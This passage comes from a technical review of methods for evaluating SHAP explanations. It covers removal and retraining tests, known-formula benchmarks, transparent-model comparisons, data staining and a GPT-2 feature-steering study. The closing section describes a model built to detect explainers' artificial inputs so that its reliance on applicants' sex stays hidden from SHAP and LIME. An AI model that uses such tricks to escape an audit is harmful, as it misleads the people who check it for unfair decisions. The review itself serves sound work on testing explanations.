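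The KernelSHAP figures are nearly useless as evidence about Shapley values, because Guo and colleagues ran it with only 10 samples. They divide each image into 196 patches, and 10 model outputs cannot determine 196 contributions. This shortage of samples could easily explain why KernelSHAP's mean rank moves from 4.2 to 12.1 between models. KernelSHAP also used 10 samples on the tabular data, where it came last of nine methods in a task with only seven features.

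DeepSHAP does not sample coalitions, and its ranks are steadier, but its correlations are still close to zero. Higher correlations are possible on this test. Score-CAM, which builds a heat map from a network's internal activations, reached 0.479 on DeiT, though only 0.015 on EfficientNet.

The mean rank also depends on which scores Guo and colleagues chose to average. Six of the ten measure only the order of the features, so a method that orders features well but scales their contributions badly can still rank high. Their own method, a neural network that learns to produce explanations, had the best or joint-best mean rank on every task. The comparison favours this method because they trained it to maximise a correlation of this kind and selected its training examples with the same ten scores.

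### Eight value functions in fraud review

The method used to remove features affects the explanation as well as the test. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), from the fraud-detection company Feedzai and the University of Porto, compared eight value functions on five datasets covering maternal health, credit, income and card fraud. They used a logistic regression and an ensemble of decision trees for each dataset. Then 37 people, only five of them professional fraud analysts, reviewed cases with the help of the explanations and made 3,735 recorded decisions.

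The study measures deletion by the model's uncertainty instead of its output. Let H₀ be the entropy of the original prediction, which is highest when the model gives both classes a probability of ½. Let Hₖ be the entropy after removing the top k features. The score is

1 − (1/M) Σ (Hₖ − H₀) / (H_M − H₀)

where the sum again runs from k = 1 to M. It is low if removing the top features quickly makes the model unsure. A drawback is that predicted fraud risks of 0.9 and 0.1 have the same entropy. If removing one feature reverses the prediction in this way, the score registers no change at that step.

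Clarity and confidence in the table are odds ratios. A clarity above 1 means reviewers were more likely than average to call the explanation clear, and a confidence above 1 means they felt surer of their decisions than with no explanation.

| Value function | What replaces removed features | Deletion | Insertion | Clarity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero baseline | Zeros | 0.11 | 0.88 | 0.57 | 1.20 |
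| Mean baseline | Averages | 0.19 | 0.83 | 1.17 | 1.49 |
| Uniform | Random values within fixed limits | 0.15 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 1.02 |
| Marginal | Values drawn together from the data | 0.16 | 0.75 | 1.18 | 1.11 |
| Joint-marginal | Values drawn separately from the data | 0.16 | 0.75 | 1.52 | 1.20 |
| Conditional | Values from similar cases | 0.16 | 0.77 | 1.23 | 1.58 |
| Counterfactual | Values that would change the prediction | 0.20 | 0.77 | 1.25 | 1.55 |
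| Filtered conditional | Values from cases with chosen model outputs | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 1.30 |

The marginal and joint-marginal versions both use interventional removal. Their deletion scores match that of conditional removal, and all eight deletion scores lie within 0.09 of one another, with standard deviations of 0.08 to 0.24. These scores therefore don't show which kind of removal gives the better ranking. The insertion scores differ more clearly, and the filtered conditional version has the best one.

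Reviewers gave the lowest clarity rating to the zero baseline, which had the best deletion score, and the second-lowest to the filtered conditional version, which had the best insertion score. They found the joint-marginal version clearest, although it tied for the lowest insertion score. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues also used the scores to predict ratings case by case, adjusting for difficulty and experience. None of the scores was associated with higher clarity or confidence, and reviewers were less confident when an explanation concentrated credit on a few features.

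The study shows that a good removal score cannot replace testing an explanation on its users. No version reliably made decisions more accurate, but the mean-baseline, conditional and counterfactual versions raised the reviewers' confidence considerably. Deletion and insertion may still measure faithfulness. Clarity and confidence are aspects of plausibility, and Jacovi and Goldberg's argument gives no reason to expect them to follow faithfulness.

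To compare the eight value functions on equal terms, Oliveira e Silva and colleagues trained neural networks to output the contributions directly. They consider the networks accurate enough that any differences can be attributed to the value functions. This is fair for the zero baseline, where the network and a long KernelSHAP run agreed on the top feature in 90% of cases. Agreement was 63% for the conditional version and 53% for the counterfactual one, so approximation error may partly explain how those two performed.

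### Steering the internal features of GPT-2

Removal tests usually change a model's inputs. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, instead changed features inside GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters. These features come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's internal state as a combination of many features, few of them active at once. Researchers often label such features by looking at the texts that activate them, which does not establish that the model uses them. Xie and Al-Moubayed wanted to know whether SHAP could identify the ones that matter for the sentiment of movie reviews. Their procedure has five steps:

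1. Run a sentence through the model and record the activations of 32,768 features at its last token, halfway through the network.
2. Train a probe, a small classifier that predicts from these activations whether the sentence is positive or negative.
3. Use SHAP to divide the probe's output among the features, and average each feature's contributions over 2,000 sentences.
4. Steer the language model by adding a set amount to one feature's activation and letting the rest of the model run.
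5. Measure how far this shifts the gap between the model's scores for "wonderful" and "awful" as the next word.

There were two probes. One was linear, so SHAP's values were exact. The other was a small neural network, which they explained with DeepSHAP. Both classified about three quarters of the sentences correctly. The importance correlation compares the size of a feature's average contribution with the size of its steering effect, ignoring signs. The directional correlation includes the signs. Both are rank correlations over the 116 features that were active often enough and had a non-zero weight in the linear probe:

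| Probe | Explanation | Importance correlation | Directional correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | SHAP | 0.256* | −0.054 |
| Linear | Probe weights | 0.096 | 0.410* |
| Neural network | SHAP | 0.279* | −0.157 |
| Neural network | Integrated Gradients | 0.278* | −0.046 |
| Neural network | Gradient × input | 0.197 | −0.031 |

An asterisk marks results that stay significant after correction for the number of tests. Gradient × input multiplies the probe's slope by the feature's distance from its background average. For the linear probe, both this method and Integrated Gradients give the same values as SHAP. Features with large SHAP values tended to have somewhat larger effects, but the relationship was weak, and SHAP did not reliably indicate whether a feature pushed the model towards "wonderful" or "awful".

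Even the importance result is fragile. The table reports results for steering at the last token, where SHAP measured the features. When Xie and Al-Moubayed steered every token, the correlation for the neural probe fell to 0.210 and was no longer significant. They also repeated the test with ten random draws of 20 features, and no result was significant after correction. However, 20 features are too few to detect a weak relationship reliably.

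A low correlation here has two possible causes, because SHAP explained the probe while the steering measured the language model. SHAP may misdescribe the probe, or it may describe the probe correctly while the probe relies on features that the language model does not use when it chooses between "wonderful" and "awful". Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this design because they wanted to judge the explanations against the language model.

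The linear probe helps show how much the second cause matters. Steering a feature changes this probe's output by exactly the feature's weight times the amount added, so the weights perfectly describe the direction of the probe's response. But their directional correlation with the language model's response is only 0.410. Much of the gap must therefore come from differences between the probe and the language model, which no explanation of the probe could remove. Measuring how steering the features changes the probe's output would test SHAP more directly.

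The way the study averages SHAP values is also a simpler explanation for the missing directional correlation. For the linear probe, a feature's average contribution is its weight times the difference between its average activation in the 2,000 sentences and in the 100 background sentences. Both samples come from the same dataset, so the difference is close to 0 and its sign is random. For example, if a feature has a weight of 2 and an average activation of 0.32 in the 2,000 sentences, its average contribution is 0.04 when the background average is 0.30 and −0.04 when the background average is 0.34. The neural probe has the same problem, since swapping a sentence with a background sentence reverses the sign of every contribution. The averaged values were therefore unlikely to predict directions, even if SHAP was faithful to each sentence.

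Xie and Al-Moubayed's results for single sentences fit this account. They took 100 sentences, switched off one feature at a time, and compared the effects with each sentence's own SHAP values and with the averaged ones. Switching off an inactive feature does nothing, so they repeated the comparison with active features only:

| Probe | Correlation | Sentence's own SHAP values | Averaged SHAP values |
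|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Importance | 0.202 | 0.285 |
| Linear | Directional | 0.144 | −0.311 |
| Neural network | Importance | 0.077 | 0.371 |
| Neural network | Directional | 0.094 | −0.438 |

Each sentence's own SHAP values predicted the direction of the model's response better than the averaged values did, though still poorly. The averaged values quite consistently predicted the wrong direction, but the same averages were used for all 100 sentences, so one unlucky background sample could explain this. The averaged values predicted importance better than the sentence's own values with the neural probe, but the difference was not significant with the linear probe.

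For the neural probe, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient × input agreed with one another (pairwise correlations of 0.42 to 0.80) far better than any of them agreed with the steering effects. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that agreement between explanation methods is no evidence that they have found the features that matter. The three methods explain the same probe, on the same sentences, against the same background, so they can easily share errors.

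In a final test, Xie and Al-Moubayed edited sentences so that they knew what had changed the sentiment. They either deleted a sentence's only sentiment word or added a short clause such as "it was wonderful" to a neutral sentence. They then checked whether the explanations gave higher scores to features whose activation had changed than to randomly chosen ones. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a changed feature scores higher than an unchanged one, so guessing gives 0.5.

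| Edit | SHAP on the sentence | Averaged SHAP | Probe weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment inserted | 0.792 | 0.792 | 0.610 |
| Sentiment deleted | 0.520 | 0.509 | 0.503 |

SHAP recovered inserted sentiment well but barely recovered deleted sentiment. The language model's preference between the two words moved in the expected direction in 77% of the deletions, so the edits did have an effect. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. Deletions may also be hard to recover because a feature that carried the deleted word is inactive afterwards and looks like any other inactive feature.

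The score of 0.792 is weaker evidence for SHAP than it appears, because the averaged values do equally well without using the edited sentence. A fixed list of features that generally matter for sentiment is therefore enough to reach that score. SHAP values computed on the sentence were slightly better at predicting how much of the edit's effect each feature carried, with a correlation of 0.536 against 0.458 for the averaged values. These results all come from one layer of one small 2019 model on one task.

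### Objections to removal tests and some corrections

An image with a third of its patches blanked out is unlike anything in the training data. If the prediction drops sharply, the cause may be the lost content or the unfamiliar blank area, and a deletion curve cannot separate the two. One can defend the deletion test in the same way as SHAP's own mixed inputs, by arguing that the output is still the model's real response.

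ROAR (Remove and Retrain) is meant to avoid testing a model on unfamiliar inputs. The researcher removes the top-ranked features from every training and test example, retrains the model, and measures how far its accuracy falls. The retrained model has learned from examples with missing features, so the test examples are not unfamiliar to it. But it is a different model and may use different features from the original. In the earlier example of a model that uses x₁ and ignores an exact copy, x₂, a retrained model could switch to x₂ without losing any accuracy. ROAR would then rate x₁ as unimportant, even though the original model used only x₁.

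Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Dual-Perspective Approach to Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods*, show another way retraining can go wrong. They altered 70% of the pixels in every image of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. One version obscured a circle in the middle, where the object usually is. Another obscured the middle and a small region at the edge, whose position depended on the class. Both removed most of the useful content, but the retrained models reached accuracies of 0.66 and 0.88, respectively. The second model could identify the class from the position of the region at the edge.

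A real explanation can leak the answer in the same way. If a method always marks the outline of the object, removing those pixels leaves a hole shaped like the object, which a retrained model can learn to recognise. Li and colleagues credit the 2022 paper that introduced ROAD, a removal test, with pointing out this leak. ROAD replaces the removed pixels with noisy values, which makes the hole harder to detect.

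A test can also favour explanations that use the same rule for removing features, as in Chen and colleagues' loan experiment. Similarly, a test that sets removed features to zero favours explanations computed with a zero baseline. Repeating the test with several removal rules is a simple safeguard, because a ranking that scores best under all of them is more convincing than one that scores best only under the rule used to compute it.

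Li and colleagues also object that deletion, insertion and retraining tests ignore the sizes of the contributions. Two explanations that rank the features in the same order get the same score, even if one gives the top feature 90% of the credit and the other gives it 11%. They propose two measures that account for size. Soundness is how much of the credit goes to features that help the model predict. Completeness, in yet another sense of the word, is how many of the helpful features the explanation identifies. In their experiments, the two measures distinguish explanation methods more clearly than the older tests do.

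Xie and Al-Moubayed add some useful controls for tests on internal features. The autoencoder reproduces the model's state imperfectly, so they compare each edited state with an unedited reconstruction, which keeps the reconstruction error out of the measured effect. They also use the edited sentences to check whether the measurement can detect a change in sentiment, because a low correlation would otherwise be impossible to interpret.

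## Whether SHAP recovers answers known in advance

Removal tests record how a model responds, but nobody knows beforehand which features ought to come out on top. Researchers can get around this by building the model or its training data so that the answer is known before they run SHAP. They have done so in three ways:

- Known formulas. The researcher writes the model as a sum of separate effects and reads each contribution from the formula.
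- Transparent models. The researcher trains a model that people can read, such as a small decision tree, and takes the important features from its structure.
- Altered training data. The researcher plants a signal in the data, trains an ordinary model, and checks whether SHAP finds the signal.

Altering the data works with any kind of model, but the researcher has to infer what the model learned. With a formula or a readable model, the researcher knows what the model computes, but there can still be several reasonable ways to turn that computation into feature contributions.

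### Three answers for one linear model

Suppose a linear model adds 2 points for each unit of a feature. The feature's value is 3, and its average in the background data is 1. With interventional removal, SHAP gives the feature a contribution of 2 · (3 − 1) = 4. One could also say the feature contributes its weight, 2, or its weight times its value, 2 · 3 = 6.

Suppose a linear model multiplies a feature by 2, and the feature is 3 for this input and 1 on average. The output rises by 2 when the feature rises by one unit, the feature's term in the formula is 6, and the output is 4 higher than it would be with the average value. All three numbers describe the model correctly, but SHAP reports 4, so a test that uses 2 or 6 as the correct answer will count SHAP's value as an error.

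The choice can also reverse a ranking:

| Feature | Weight | Value | Average | Weight × value | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 0 |

B comes first by weight and by weight times value. SHAP puts it last, because this input has an average value of B.

Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, criticise two earlier evaluations for treating a linear model's weights as its true contributions. Carmichael and Scheirer instead multiply each weight by the feature's value and then correct for the baseline. For feature A, the average effect is 2 · 1 = 2, and adding it to SHAP's 4 gives the 6 in the formula.

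Another way to avoid the mismatch is to use Shapley values as the known answer. *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (Liu, Khandagale and White, 2021) provides synthetic datasets for which the conditional expectations that Shapley values require can be computed efficiently. These datasets can test how accurately a method estimates Shapley values, but not whether Shapley values describe a model well.

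### Models with a known formula

The largest test of this kind comes from Carmichael and Scheirer (2021), in *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers*. Their 2023 paper adds analysis but reports the same results on real data, so it is not an independent confirmation. The method has five steps:

1. Write the model as a sum of effects, each of which depends on one or more features.
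2. Evaluate each effect at the explained input. The result is its true contribution.
3. Put effects that share features into one group, and add up the SHAP values of the features in each group.
4. Add the average of the group's effects over the background data.
5. Compare the totals with the true contributions.

The third step is necessary because SHAP gives one number per feature, while an interaction belongs to several features at once. Take the model 2x₁ + x₂x₃ and the input (3, 2, 5). Let the features be independent, with averages of 1, 0 and 0:

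| Effect | True contribution | SHAP values | Average effect | SHAP total after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x₁ | 6 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| x₂x₃ | 10 | 5 + 5 | 0 | 10 |

The main error measure is cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the true contributions and those in the explanation, with each list treated as a vector. It is 0 if the vectors point in the same direction, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite. For example, if the true contributions are 3 and 4 and the explanation has 4 and 3, the distance is 0.04. Cosine distance ignores the overall size of the contributions, so Carmichael and Scheirer also report Euclidean distance.

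They generated 2,000 random formulas with different numbers of features, interactions and unused features, and discarded 16 that produced invalid numbers. They compared KernelSHAP with four other methods:

- LIME.
- SHAPR, Aas and colleagues' software for conditional removal.
- MAPLE, which fits a local linear model with the help of a tree ensemble.
- Partial dependence plots (PDP), which show a feature's average effect at each of its values.

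KernelSHAP produced explanations for 91% of the formulas, compared with 82% for PDP, 80% for MAPLE, 40% for SHAPR and 39% for LIME. Some methods ran out of memory or time. Others, including KernelSHAP, failed when they changed features and created inputs at which the formula could not be evaluated. For instance, log(x₁x₂) has a real value at (0.5, 0.5) and at (−0.5, −0.5), but not at the mixture (0.5, −0.5).

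KernelSHAP came closest to the true contributions on both measures. Every method's error grew with the number of features, the number of interactions and the number of features in each interaction. LIME seemed to improve with more features only because it failed on the harder formulas.

Carmichael and Scheirer then used real data to train generalised additive models (GAMs), which add up smooth curves, and neural networks built as sums of smaller networks. The table gives the average cosine distance. The matching score measures how closely the model's effects correspond to single features. An effect of one feature scores 1, and an interaction of two scores 0.5.

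| Dataset | Model | Matching score | SHAP | LIME | MAPLE | PDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | GAM | 0.98 | 0.001 | 0.709 | 0.652 | 0.340 |
| Boston housing | Neural network | 0.98 | 0.001 | 0.182 | 0.431 | 0.278 |
| COMPAS reoffending | GAM | 0.97 | 0.000 | 0.781 | 0.863 | 0.821 |
| COMPAS reoffending | Neural network | 0.97 | 0.001 | 0.062 | 0.274 | 0.328 |
| FICO credit | GAM | 0.66 | 0.003 | 0.949 | 0.962 | 0.795 |
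| FICO credit | Neural network | 0.66 | 0.001 | 0.193 | 0.270 | 0.761 |
| MNIST digits | Neural network | 0.50 | 0.049 | 0.253 | 0.318 | 0.660 |

SHAP's greater accuracy can matter a great deal in an audit. One feature in the Boston data encodes the proportion of Black residents in a town, and the neural network used it to predict house prices. SHAP's contributions for this feature were off by 0.13 times the interquartile range of the true contributions. The error was 1.68 times that range for SHAPR and 3.04 times for LIME, while MAPLE missed the effect altogether.

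Part of LIME's deficit arises because the test defines a contribution much as SHAP does. When an effect depends on one feature, the exact SHAP value is the effect minus its average, so the correction restores the true contribution. LIME estimates slopes instead. If the effect is x² and x is 0.5, the true contribution is 0.25, but multiplying the slope, 1, by x gives 0.5. The test therefore counts an accurate slope as an error.

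Exact SHAP values would also get a perfect score on interactions. The linearity and dummy axioms imply that only the features in an effect share it, and that their shares add up to the effect minus its average. The total for each group of features is therefore right however SHAP divides the credit within the group. In the example above, contributions of 50 and −40 for x₂ and x₃ would get the same score as 5 and 5.

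Carmichael and Scheirer attribute the decline on harder formulas to the explainers' underlying assumptions, such as independent features and local linearity. But they drew every feature in the synthetic data independently. SHAP's growing error there must come mainly from the computation, probably from sampling too few coalitions, rather than from the way Shapley values treat interactions.

The test can also miss a failure that users would care about. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2026) discusses the function (x₁ − x₂)², explained at (1, 1) against the reference (0, 0). Integrated Gradients gives both features 0, although changing either one changes the output. Exact SHAP values are also 0, because each feature raises the output by 1 if it is added first and lowers it by 1 if it is added second. The grouped total of 0 matches the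 true value of the formula, so the explanation passes.

If a single interaction involves every feature, the test only checks that the contributions add up to the output. Carmichael and Scheirer acknowledge that the test would therefore be uninformative for most deep networks, which is why they report the matching score. SHAP's best results are on models with scores near 1, which have almost no interaction effects to divide among features.

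When features are independent, conditional and interventional removal give the same values if computed exactly, so SHAPR's larger errors on the formulas reflect poor estimates. The Boston features are correlated, so some of SHAPR's error there (cosine distances of 0.111 and 0.209) may arise because it estimates conditional values, which measure something different from interventional ones.

### Models that people can read

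Velmurugan, Ouyang and colleagues (2023), in *Through the looking glass*, trained 35 transparent models on 14 public datasets: 14 decision trees, 14 linear or logistic regressions and 7 naive Bayes classifiers. A naive Bayes classifier multiplies together how likely each feature's value is under a given class. They took the important features from each kind of model as follows:

| Model | Important features |
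|---|---|
| Decision tree | All features on the path that the input follows |
| Linear or logistic regression | Features with the largest weights |
| Naive Bayes | Features whose values differ most in likelihood between the two classes |

They compared these features with the ones each explanation scored highest. Precision is the share of the explanation's top features that are truly important, and recall is the share of the important features that the explanation finds. They also compared the complete rankings with Kendall's tau. The table averages their published results over the models of each kind:

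| Model | Method | Precision | Recall | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | SHAP | 0.99 | 0.38 | 0.66 |
| Decision tree | LIME | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| Linear or logistic regression | SHAP | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Linear or logistic regression | LIME | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Naive Bayes | SHAP | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Naive Bayes | LIME | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.59 |

SHAP did worst on linear models, which should be the easiest to explain. On a model that predicts students' scores, SHAP's precision was only 0.08. As in the linear example, this is because the reference answer is a feature's weight, which is the same for every student, while a SHAP value also depends on how far the student's value for that feature is from the average. LIME reports the weights of a linear fit, which are the same kind of quantity as the reference answer.

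Velmurugan and colleagues give the formula w(x − mean) for SHAP values and explain that these values do not fully match a feature's importance to the model. But they also list inaccuracy on linear and logistic regression as a weakness of SHAP. This does not follow, since their software for linear models computes SHAP values directly from the weights and averages. The result is still a useful warning against reading a SHAP ranking as a ranking of weights.

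The low recall on decision trees is mostly due to the rule for choosing the top features. A feature counted only if its score was below the highest score by no more than 5% of the range of scores. With scores of 10, 9, 4 and 0, the cut-off is 9.5, so only one feature qualifies. When only one feature qualifies and the tree's path contains five, recall cannot exceed 0.2, even if SHAP ranks all five above the rest.

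The precision of 0.99 is more informative because it means SHAP's top feature was almost always on the path. This is compatible with Huang and Marques-Silva's finding that irrelevant features often outrank relevant ones in decision trees. A path can include features that are not needed to guarantee the prediction, and precision here measures only the few highest scores.

For naive Bayes, the reference answer is itself questionable, because it ranks features by the difference between their likelihoods under the two classes, while the model multiplies likelihoods. Suppose one feature's value has a likelihood of 0.02 under the predicted class and 0.01 under the other, while a second feature's value has likelihoods of 0.9 and 0.8. The second feature ranks higher because its difference is 0.1 rather than 0.01, but the first doubles the odds of the predicted class, while the second raises them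 by only 12.5%. SHAP's lead over LIME on these models is therefore hard to interpret, even though the models themselves are transparent.

### Training data with a planted signal

In *Data Staining*, Sippy, Bansal and Weld (2020) planted rules in three collections of online reviews. They chose two words at random, found the training reviews containing both, and gave them all whichever label, positive or negative, was rarer among them. They then trained a classifier to predict a review's label from its words. If the classifier has learned the rule, an explanation of its prediction for a review with a changed label should rank both words among the most important.

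They compared KernelSHAP and LIME with a simple greedy method that looks for the words whose removal changes the output most. For each explanation, they recorded the share of the two planted words that appeared among its top one to five words. They repeated this with five random rules for each combination of dataset and model, explaining 50 reviews each time.

The greedy method was the best or among the best in most tests on random forests, boosted trees and neural networks. SHAP and LIME did better on single decision trees, and the three methods performed about equally on logistic regression. SHAP was consistently weak on boosted trees, though Sippy and colleagues suspect that TreeSHAP would have done better than the general version they used.

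They were surprised that the greedy method succeeded, because it ignores interactions and their rules depend on two words together. But if the method scores each word by removing it from the complete review, it is well suited to this kind of rule. Removing either word undoes the whole joint effect, as with the steady job and the payment record in the credit example, so each word gets full credit for that effect. SHAP splits the credit between them, so a third word, such as "awful", can rank above both in its list.

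A rule in which either word was enough to set the label would favour SHAP. Removing one word would then change nothing, as in Štrumbelj and Kononenko's example of 1 OR 1, but SHAP would still give credit to both. The result therefore supports the greedy method for rules that require both words, but is weak evidence about which method is more faithful in general. Sippy and colleagues also caution that the ranking may not hold for other kinds of data or rules.

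A more basic problem is that the model might not use the planted signal. Sippy and colleagues kept a model only if it agreed with the rule on at least 90% of the affected test reviews, and average agreement was 95%. They could also inspect the logistic regression and decision tree models directly, and the planted words were always among the most important features. For the other models, they could check only the predictions.

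If a planted word always appears together with another word, the classifier can make the right predictions from the other word instead, and the test will penalise an explanation that correctly reports this. Sippy and colleagues argue that this affects all methods equally, so the error averages out over many random rules. But it may not average out, because a method that divides credit between the two words will usually list the planted one, whichever word the model uses, while a method that lists only the word in use will sometimes be marked wrong.

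Cai and colleagues make the same point about training in general, noting that standard machine-learning theory doesn't guarantee that a trained model uses every feature relevant to the task. It may ignore some informative features entirely because others carry the same information. They tested gradient-based methods on image classifiers, not KernelSHAP or DeepSHAP, so their scores don't confirm or overturn the earlier results for SHAP.

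One remedy is to plant a signal that the model can't replace with other features. According to Carmichael and Scheirer, *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, by Zhou, Booth, Ribeiro and Shah, alters a dataset to force the model to rely on certain features. Those features count as the correct answer as long as they make the model more accurate. The reasoning is strongest when nothing else predicts the label, because then, if half the labels are positive, a model that is right 95% of the time must be using the planted features. High accuracy doesn't show how to divide the credit among them, however, so the design is better for testing whether SHAP finds the features than for testing the sizes of the contributions it assigns.

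*OpenXAI* (2022) offers a stronger guarantee by proving that any accurate model trained on its synthetic data must follow the feature importances stated in advance. Its data generator makes the features independent and creates clearly separated neighbourhoods, each with its own stated importances. The generator is part of a benchmark that covers six explanation methods, 11 measures, 16 models and eight real or synthetic datasets.

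When features are independent, none can act as a proxy for another, which removes the main weakness of Data Staining. Independence also makes interventional and conditional removal equivalent, so such data cannot help anyone choose between them. A comparison with SHAP still depends on whether the stated importances use the same baseline as SHAP. Even a model that follows the planted weights exactly can have SHAP values that rank the features differently, as with features A and B.

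### From small models to large ones

The models in these tests were small. Carmichael and Scheirer shrank the digit images to 12 by 10 pixels and used only some of the ten digits. Sippy and colleagues' classifiers took as input only which words a review contained, not their order. Xie and Al-Moubayed tested SHAP on a language model by planting known edits in sentences, and SHAP recovered inserted sentiment much better than deleted sentiment.

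Carmichael and Scheirer say that their test can expose a poor explainer but cannot prove that one is faithful for all models. They give a nuanced "no" to the question of whether additive explainers can explain additive models, and they argue that a method that struggles with simple models should not be trusted with complex ones. For SHAP, this argument mostly concerns computation, because running KernelSHAP longer can reduce the error they measured.

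SHAP can succeed on random formulas and still fail on a model designed to mislead. Carmichael and Scheirer cite research in which LIME and SHAP failed to reveal a model's prejudiced decisions because the model detected artificial inputs. Suppose, for example, that real loan applications contain ten pairs of duplicate features, such as the same income in two currencies. The model decides by the applicant's sex if every pair agrees, and by a harmless feature if any pair disagrees. Every real decision therefore depends on sex alone.

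Let sex and the harmless feature each be 0 or 1, and let the model return the value of whichever one it uses. The applicant has 1 for both, the reference has 0 for both, and the two people also differ in all ten pairs. With interventional removal, most coalitions contain one half of some pair without the other, and the model then switches to the harmless feature. The exact Shapley values are:

| Number of duplicate pairs | Sex | Harmless feature | Each duplicate |
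|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0 |

Sex gets credit only if, when it is added, no pair of duplicates has one member present and the other missing. This becomes unlikely as the number of pairs grows. Better sampling would not help, because these values are exact. Conditional removal would help, because it fills in a missing duplicate from its partner, so the two always match. Sex then gets all the credit if it is independent of the other features.
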